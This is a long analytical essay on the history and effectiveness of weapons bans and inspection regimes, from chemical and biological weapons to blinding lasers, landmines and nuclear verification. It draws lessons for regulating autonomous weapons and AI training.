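Governments first tried to ban gas at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had used it on a large scale, by outlawing projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Germany argued correctly that a canister is not a projectile, but its army had already fired gas shells twice in the preceding months, with no effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) puts the war's total at 66 million gas shells and about 90,000 deaths from gas, less than 1% of all the dead. Because few soldiers with protective gear died, gas was much more effective at frightening troops than at winning battles.

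The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has a simpler rule, which is not to use gas in war, but it has no inspectors or penalties. Many governments joined on the condition that the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas against them, so for them it was a promise not to use gas first.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Their armies hardly used any in Europe, apart from a few incidents in Poland that may have been accidental or unauthorised. Moral objections cannot explain Germany's restraint, because its government was murdering people in gas chambers at the time.

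Fear of retaliation is a large part of why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the Allies and chemical warfare, says that gas was always an option in Western strategy and that enemy use was always the trigger. The low military value of gas made the threat more effective, since nobody wanted to invite gas attacks for so little gain. Scharre and Lamberth think this is the main difference from the First World War, when armies did not yet know how little gas would achieve. If Germany had invaded, Britain planned to use ordinary explosives on the beaches and keep gas for captured ports, where the dockworkers would be unprotected. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (2000) gives further reasons for German restraint: many of the newest agents were not ready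 to deliver when war began, the early victories came without gas, and raw materials ran short.

These explanations fit the Pacific less well. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces, and an American general, Alden Waitt, considered gas the most promising weapon against the caves from which Japanese soldiers were killing many Americans. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* uses this case against the view that gas was useless. It also mentions scores of wars in which a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none. Stigma probably mattered in the Pacific, at least to President Roosevelt, who detested gas and had publicly ruled out using it first.

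The 1925 Protocol did not bind the United States, which ratified it only in 1975. Some countries that had ratified it used gas anyway. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983 and then against its own Kurdish population. (Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides in the Iran–Iraq war used chemical weapons, but the evidence against Iran is much thinner.) Japan, which had not ratified, used gas in China. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017) adds Egypt's attacks in Yemen in the 1960s and says Iraq's attacks killed thousands. In nearly every case the victims could not retaliate with gas.

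In a statistical study of twentieth-century wars between states, Damir Kovačević and two colleagues concluded that a norm against gas explains its non-use better than deterrence does. Allison and Herzog (2019) replied in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* that the study presents some data and rival explanations inaccurately, and that the effect might have other causes. They also note that chemical attacks continue in settings the study left out. In Syria's civil war, for example, the government gassed its own people both before and after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

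During the Second World War, fear of reprisals probably did more than the Protocol to prevent gas attacks. The Protocol mainly helped by setting a limit that enemies could easily recognise, since a single gas attack would have shown that the other side had broken it. Restraint in bombing cities was much more fragile. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities, also for fear of reprisals, but one night German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain responded by bombing Germany.

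The treaty's influence grew later. After the great powers had fought a total war almost without chemical weapons, using gas came to look like the act of an outlaw government. That stigma helped produce the 1993 convention, which bans possession and has inspectors.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, which goes much further than the 1925 ban on use. The convention did not create an inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia made the only formal complaint of this kind, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it.

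For the United States, the treaty mostly recorded its 1969 decision to renounce germ weapons. President Nixon's advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and almost redundant for a country with nuclear weapons, and did not want poorer countries to see them as a cheap substitute. There was also pressure at home, where Americans were protesting against the use of herbicides in Vietnam and thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near a site in Utah where the army tested nerve gas.

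The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it on an enormous scale. Scharre and Lamberth note that it was building its second-generation weapons programme when it signed, and the work continued into the 1990s. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about that explanation until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

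None of the four motives restrained the Soviet government. Because it kept its programme secret, Soviet citizens could not protest, and other countries could not retaliate or be shocked when they had not confirmed that the programme existed. The Soviet military also saw more value in germ weapons than the Americans did. Ken Alibek, once the programme's deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspectors did harm both by helping the Soviet Union hide its programme and by leaving the United States with no good way to prove that it had ended its own.

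Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because vaccine makers use much of the same equipment, and that visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The talks then collapsed. Wan and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they say that the major powers that blocked this protocol are the ones now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States did the blocking in 2001, and Russia has been at least as obstructive on autonomous weapons. But their comparison between the technologies is sound, because states can develop both biological and autonomous weapons on civilian equipment, and an army can take an AI model built for logistics and use it for targeting.

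No government has openly used germs in war since 1972, and none admits to wanting them. The treaty has probably strengthened the stigma against biological weapons. But their low military value seems to explain the lack of attacks better, and the Soviet programme shows that stigma does little to stop a government from building weapons it can hide.

### Blinding lasers

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often point to blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them in war. Doswald-Beck (1996), then a senior lawyer at the ICRC, recounts the history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare laser attacks on people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and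 the law. Opponents of a ban kept asking why blinding a soldier was worse than killing him, and nobody has given a very satisfying answer.

Indifference hindered the campaign to ban blinding lasers as much as opposition did. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, displayed a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major use. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future could now see them on sale.

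At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol on blinding lasers outright. Three members of Congress were already pressing the Clinton administration to support such a protocol. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American systems, and on 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 31 August, the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle laser, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The next day, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations for a ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) calls this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

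States adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It entered into force on 30 July 1998, after twenty ratifications, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014). It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and accidental blinding by a rangefinder is not a breach. The protocol does not forbid states to make or keep blinding lasers.

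*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reported that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had ever used such a weapon in armed conflict. Some uses of lasers have still caused disputes. In February 2023, for example, the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of shining a laser at one of its vessels and temporarily blinding the crew. Even if true, the accusation would not establish a violation, because the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently.

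This is fairly strong evidence that a treaty process caused restraint, because two countries had weapons close to production and the American one was under contract. Domestic pressure was the main reason for Washington's restraint, and the approaching conference gave legislators a deadline. But the ban also required little sacrifice from the Pentagon, which gave up one way of using lasers and kept all the uses it cared about. Perry's announcement described those uses at much greater length than the prohibition.

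### Landmines and cluster munitions

Before the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the CCW had tried to regulate them by requiring armies to mark minefields and keep mines away from civilians. Scharre and Lamberth call such CCW rules "a miserable failure". Armies often ignored the rules, and mines stayed in the ground after the soldiers left. The coalition treaties on landmines and cluster munitions therefore forbade states to own the weapons at all.

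The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have had impressive results on stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by campaigners, counts 94 states that have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Its sister publication, Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), counts 42 states that have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. A new government could not easily reverse this, because it would have to buy new weapons.

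Casualty totals are a poor measure of whether states are keeping the mine ban treaty, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade bombs, and some of the weapons had been in the ground for decades. Researchers recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The total for 2025 was 6,929, a five-year high, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% of the victims were civilians. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, and Syria had 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

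Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than the year before, according to the demining charity MAG (2026). New attacks caused 946 of these casualties and old remnants caused 117 (Mines Action Canada, *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists five states that used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. None of the five belongs to the treaty banning cluster munitions, and nobody has confirmed any use by a party since states adopted it in 2008.

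That record is perfect partly because states that expected to need cluster munitions stayed out. The treaty may mainly have committed its members to what they already planned to do. The landmine treaty has more members, 162 at the latest count, including some that turned out to need the weapon. Ukraine joined, was invaded, and has used mines against Russia. It also says it has suspended the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and five of Russia's other neighbours have withdrawn.

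Supporters reply that the bans influence even countries that haven't joined them, by stigmatising the weapons. Wan and colleagues argue that users of cluster munitions now suffer real damage to their reputations. Cluster Munition Monitor notes that Israel and Cambodia, which are not parties to the ban, both protested when others allegedly used the weapons against them. This is decent evidence of stigma, though a government can protest about a weapon and still want it. Human Rights Watch lists Israel among the countries with recent evidence of production. Although the United States never joined the mine ban treaty, it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and promised in 2014 not to use them outside Korea. But in late 2024 it announced two transfers of such mines to Ukraine.

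Many governments would not have paid to destroy so many weapons if the treaties had not imposed a legal duty and a deadline. The stigma against these weapons has restrained states that were fairly safe, but it has had much less effect on states that were fighting for survival or cared little for their reputation.

### How AI compares

In 2015 Human Rights Watch urged governments to follow the laser precedent and ban fully autonomous weapons in advance. Crootof, a law professor who favours some regulation, answered with a list of twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is not very effective, has substitutes or causes unnecessary suffering, or if others can identify breaches. She thought lasers had many of these traits, but that only one, campaigners' involvement, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

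The largest difference between autonomous weapons and these precedents is military value. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are uniquely effective where a human could not survive or could not react quickly enough. Armies also have some already. On a broad definition, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts missiles that home in on enemy radar, guns that defend a position automatically, and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. However, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, which would reduce their military value as well as endanger civilians. Armies learned how little gas could achieve only after using it in a world war, and they may be just as slow to give up on AI weapons.

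Fear of retaliation deters a breach only if the enemy would notice it. Soldiers knew immediately when they had been gassed, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one. The threat also weakens once both sides use the weapon, because neither has much left to threaten. Mutual fear could still restrain a capability that both sides have but have not yet used, such as a mass drone attack on a city. This might work even without a treaty, at least between governments that can trace an attack and respond to it.

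Autonomous weapons already carry some stigma, since many people find the idea of killer robots repellent. But the older taboos mostly concern a particular kind of suffering, such as choking or going blind, and an autonomous drone kills with ordinary explosive. The war in Ukraine has weakened the stigma further by linking AI-enabled drones with the defence of an invaded country. Domestic opponents would also find it harder to succeed than in 1995, when Congress was objecting to fifty prototypes rather than to a technology that generals expect to transform war.

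A ban would have to restrain many more actors than the laser ban did, because a small group can build an armed drone from commercial components and software. It would also have to cover something narrower than AI as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which no serious power could have kept, although states did restrict some industrial products.

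### Narrow rules on the laser pattern

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a ban on a new technology should define the banned weapons by what they are meant to do, because technical details soon go out of date. The laser protocol did this by banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, a repellent purpose, and armies had other weapons they could use instead.

The closest AI equivalent is probably a ban on weapons specifically designed to select people for attack by ethnicity, religion, sex or age, a danger Russell has stressed. An army that obeys the law of war does not need such a weapon, and most people would find it vile. The ban should cover choosing victims by such a trait but allow protective uses, such as software that recognises children in order to spare them. A weapon's purpose is harder to establish when it depends on software than when it requires particular hardware, as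 a blinding laser does, because a software update could switch a drone's targets from tanks to people of one ethnic group.

A rule that no machine may make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon has similar advantages, since it is short and leaders have little wish to hand over that decision. But an enemy could not observe a breach, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge. The Soviet germ programme is a precedent for such hidden breaches, though a leader has less to gain from secretly giving up control of a nuclear arsenal than from secretly building one.

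The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is clear enough, but states would have to give up much more, since infantry are among the main targets in most wars. Scharre and Lamberth mention a rule that would be easier to check, a ban on all small armed drones regardless of their software. That may have sounded feasible in 2022, but both armies in Ukraine have since relied on such drones for several years, and banning them now would be about as hard as banning rifles.

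A limit on training frontier models would resemble the germ convention much more than the laser ban, because it would restrict development in civilian buildings. Stigma alone would be a very weak safeguard for it.

### Whether a ban has to wait for a disaster

Hinton expects something very nasty to happen before states agree on rules for battle robots, but only some earlier weapons bans followed that pattern.

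| Ban | Did large-scale harm come first? | Did states keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | No | Yes in spirit, though armies use other small exploding projectiles |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | No | No, it collapsed in the First World War |
| Bombs dropped from balloons, 1899 | No | No, airships bombed cities from 1914 |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Yes | Mostly in Europe; not in Ethiopia or the Iran–Iraq war |
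| Germ weapons, 1972 | Partly, in Japanese attacks on China | No known open use, but a vast Soviet programme |
| Changing the environment as a weapon, 1977 | No | Yes |
| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | No | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Mostly, among parties |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Yes, among parties |

Six of these ten bans came before any large-scale harm, and states have broadly kept four of those six, so a ban can work without a disaster first. But all four covered weapons that armies could easily do without. The two that failed covered gas and air power, whose value nobody yet knew, and both broke down in the first year of a major war. Scharre and Lamberth see the same trade-off. An early ban is easier because no army depends on the weapon yet, but governments are reluctant to give up something that might win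 a war.

Disasters do not reliably produce bans either. States kept their bombers after bombing destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, and they kept nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Gas, mines and cluster munitions became easier to ban once armies had learned they could manage without them and campaigners could point to the victims.

The strike on the school at Minab may already have tested whether an attack would lead governments to prohibit uses of AI. Nine months later, governments at the Geneva conference settled for a mandate without prohibitions. But AI's role in the strike is disputed, whereas gas was clearly the cause of the casualties at Ypres.

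## Treaties with inspectors: nuclear and chemical weapons

Most arms control agreements have never had independent inspectors. Wan and colleagues took their 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and sorted them into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has a right of access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
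- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows.
- **None:** this is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from a two-day research event and give a minor regional agreement the same weight as a treaty with 190 members. The top level is meant to require an independent body, but the examples include American–Soviet treaties whose parties inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which had no inspectors. Part of the drop after 2000 probably reflects earlier success, since most states had by then accepted both nuclear and chemical inspectors and had less left to agree on.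 The counts also don't show whether the parties kept the agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, which describes the database, lists a separate dataset on verification mechanisms that might allow a closer comparison.

### Counting missiles

In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting launchers for long-range missiles, and each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that governments have accepted this method fairly readily. But a photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

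The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave both countries three years to destroy theirs. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and confirmed that the bases had closed. They could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first. Each country stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. By May 1991 American inspectors had watched the Soviet Union eliminate 1,846 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

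One legal missile caused particular trouble. The Soviet Union planned to turn some bases for the banned SS-20 into bases for the SS-25, which the treaty allowed because it could fly 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads, though, and the SS-25 only one. Warheads emit neutrons, so the two governments agreed on a test, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes:

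1. In summer 1989 an American team measured known missiles of both types at Soviet bases. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while their hosts watched and recorded the same data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister.
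4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have the hosts open it.

Even a margin of 50% was enough to tell one warhead from three, and the test revealed very little about how the Soviet Union built its warheads.

Later treaties counted the warheads on long-range missiles. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so counting missiles gave an upper limit on warheads. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile and capped the total at 1,550. On short-notice visits, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more, because neither side normally kept bombs on its aircraft and inspectors would have found nothing to count.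 According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each missile also had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new one left Votkinsk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year each side made all 18 inspections it was allowed and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications.

Neither treaty had a judge to settle disputes. In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. It gave Moscow the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's commission could discuss the dispute but not settle it, and inspectors could not check the claims on site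 because the right to inspections had ended in 2001. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, which also freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. According to an American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The assessment is uncertain because, without inspections, the United States had to rely on satellites, which can find missiles but cannot count the warheads on them. Russia later offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but Washington did not respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in decades, no binding limits apply to the two arsenals, and the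 two governments were not negotiating new ones that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other parties from acquiring them. Those other parties must accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards focus on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining material fit for a bomb is harder than designing or assembling one.

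Nuclear power stations and fuel plants keep accounts of their nuclear material, which their governments report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything on each visit. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

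Accounts of nuclear material are never perfect. In 2003 Japan disclosed that a plant at Tokai had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than its records implied, enough in theory for about 25 bombs. Few people suspected theft, because the plant handled plutonium dissolved in liquids, where small measurement errors accumulate.

Iraq exposed a much larger gap in the safeguards, which mainly checked what a state declared. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha during the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. The agency discovered the full weapons programme, which Iraq had not declared, only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

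In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires a state to declare more and lets inspectors visit other sites at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought one into force. States that refused a voluntary compliance meeting for the Geneva Conventions accepted much stronger monitoring under the protocol, but only after Iraq had shown how badly the old system could fail. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under it, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record.

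In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States preferred its own intelligence and invaded with its allies that month. Searches afterwards found no such programme, so the inspections had been accurate but had not prevented the invasion.

**North Korea** declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples soon indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003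 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the agency had detected the problem.

**Iran's** nuclear program has met nearly every kind of response. An opposition group exposed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and exceptionally close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran then exceeded them, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

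On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned that September. Since the attacks, Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities. The agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, is 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

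Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November 2026 that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also fears that others will misuse confidential information about its programme. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", saying that the agency had lost track of its enriched uranium for a year and a half and that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Earlier attacks on the sites wrecked much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but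 they also deprived other countries of their best information about the enriched uranium it had already made.

### Chemical factories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors first had to confirm that states were destroying their declared weapons. Eight states declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Inspectors must also make sure that the ordinary chemical industry does not produce new weapons.

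The convention applies to companies through national law. Each party must make the forbidden acts crimes and set up a national authority that collects reports from industry. These reports cover chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes but which a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year must declare it, and a plant that makes more than ten tonnes can be inspected. The OPCW normally makes about 240 industrial inspections a year. Companies can negotiate what inspectors see to protect trade secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

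National law can also weaken the system. The 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty that relied on national legislation would be open to similar exceptions, and a government would be especially tempted to use them for a company that supplied its armed forces.

The convention allows any party that suspects another of cheating to demand a challenge inspection at any site in that party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. On paper this is one of the strongest powers in arms control, yet no party used it in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. The power may still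 deter some cheating, but it becomes less credible if nobody uses it.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Russia and the United States pressed it to give up its weapons, and it agreed in order to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Within a year, despite the civil war, the OPCW had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the Syrian government had hidden some of its weapons and went on using gas.

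At first, OPCW investigators could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team with the UN could assign blame until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW that power. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In response, the parties suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria and Russia had repeatedly denied that the Syrian government used such weapons (L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

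Syria's suspension in April 2021 was the first for any member, according to Newsday. It was to last until Syria completed a list of corrective measures, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government did not complete them. The penalty expressed disapproval and was hard for Russia to block, but losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

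Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the state news agency reported (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The inspectors had kept the case open through years of obstruction and had to report every month to their own council and the UN Security Council (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026), but it took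 a change of government to get the remaining weapons.

### When inspection succeeds

Inspection worked best when the weapons or materials were easy to count. Missiles are large and distinct, and each can carry a serial number. Uranium is harder to count, as Tokai showed, but it is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later. Many chemicals are harder still because factories use them for ordinary products, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sets thresholds, and inspectors visit only some of the plants above them.

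Arms control is also easier when there are few suppliers. A new Soviet missile came out of a known factory gate. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group to control sales, which forced would-be buyers into slower and riskier routes. But the controls had serious gaps, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

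Inspections can't be more intrusive than states will tolerate. In nuclear arms inspections, covers over warheads and neutron counts taken outside a canister let each side check a narrow question without learning much else. Negotiators never found a similar compromise for biological weapons.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations for verified treaties. The more convincing is that each side had much to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to detect it. They also think such treaties need the two sides to trust each other at a time when each is highly vulnerable to the other, but a state that already trusted its rival would have little reason to demand inspections. The INF talks support the first explanation. The Soviet Union walked out in 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and signed four years later, when both sides had missiles that could reach important targets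 within minutes. The NPT is different because most of its parties have no nuclear weapons with which to threaten the states that keep theirs. These parties accept inspection in return for civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours.

Even with all these advantages, somebody must be willing to act on a finding. In North Korea and Syria the inspectors did their job, but the outcome depended on what the great powers wanted. Russia helped to disarm Syria in 2013 but protected it from 2017 onwards. The OPCW's member states got round Russia's veto by holding their own vote, but they could take away only the rights that came with membership in the organisation.

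### Whether the nuclear comparison fits AI

Several AI proposals borrow from these systems. The MIRI draft combines declarations, monitored sites and challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the nuclear and chemical regimes as models for a way to pause large training runs. Critics doubt the comparison is sound.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main criticisms are that:

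- AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has one narrow use;
- software is intangible and much harder to detect than uranium;
- private companies lead the work on AI, while governments built the bomb;
- AI changes faster than institutions can respond;
- governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules.

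The detection problem is the most serious one for a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain it with the neutron test, in which American and Soviet experts could take the same measurement and compare it with a standard they had both accepted. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will behave dangerously, and attempts to explain a model from its internal workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI, which don't require agreed limits.

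They are less persuasive when they contrast the large infrastructure behind nuclear weapons with AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Some advances do happen there, but the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects. Baker argues that a treaty focused on chips could reduce the problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before. This depends on preparation, including ways to check how a chip is being used without exposing the owner's data. Other researchers in Hatz's review warn that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find, and a finished model, unlike a bomb, can spread as a file.

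Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, see which policies would fail for AI, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it helps less with copying the IAEA, because whether a particular tool would work for AI depends heavily on how AI differs from nuclear technology.

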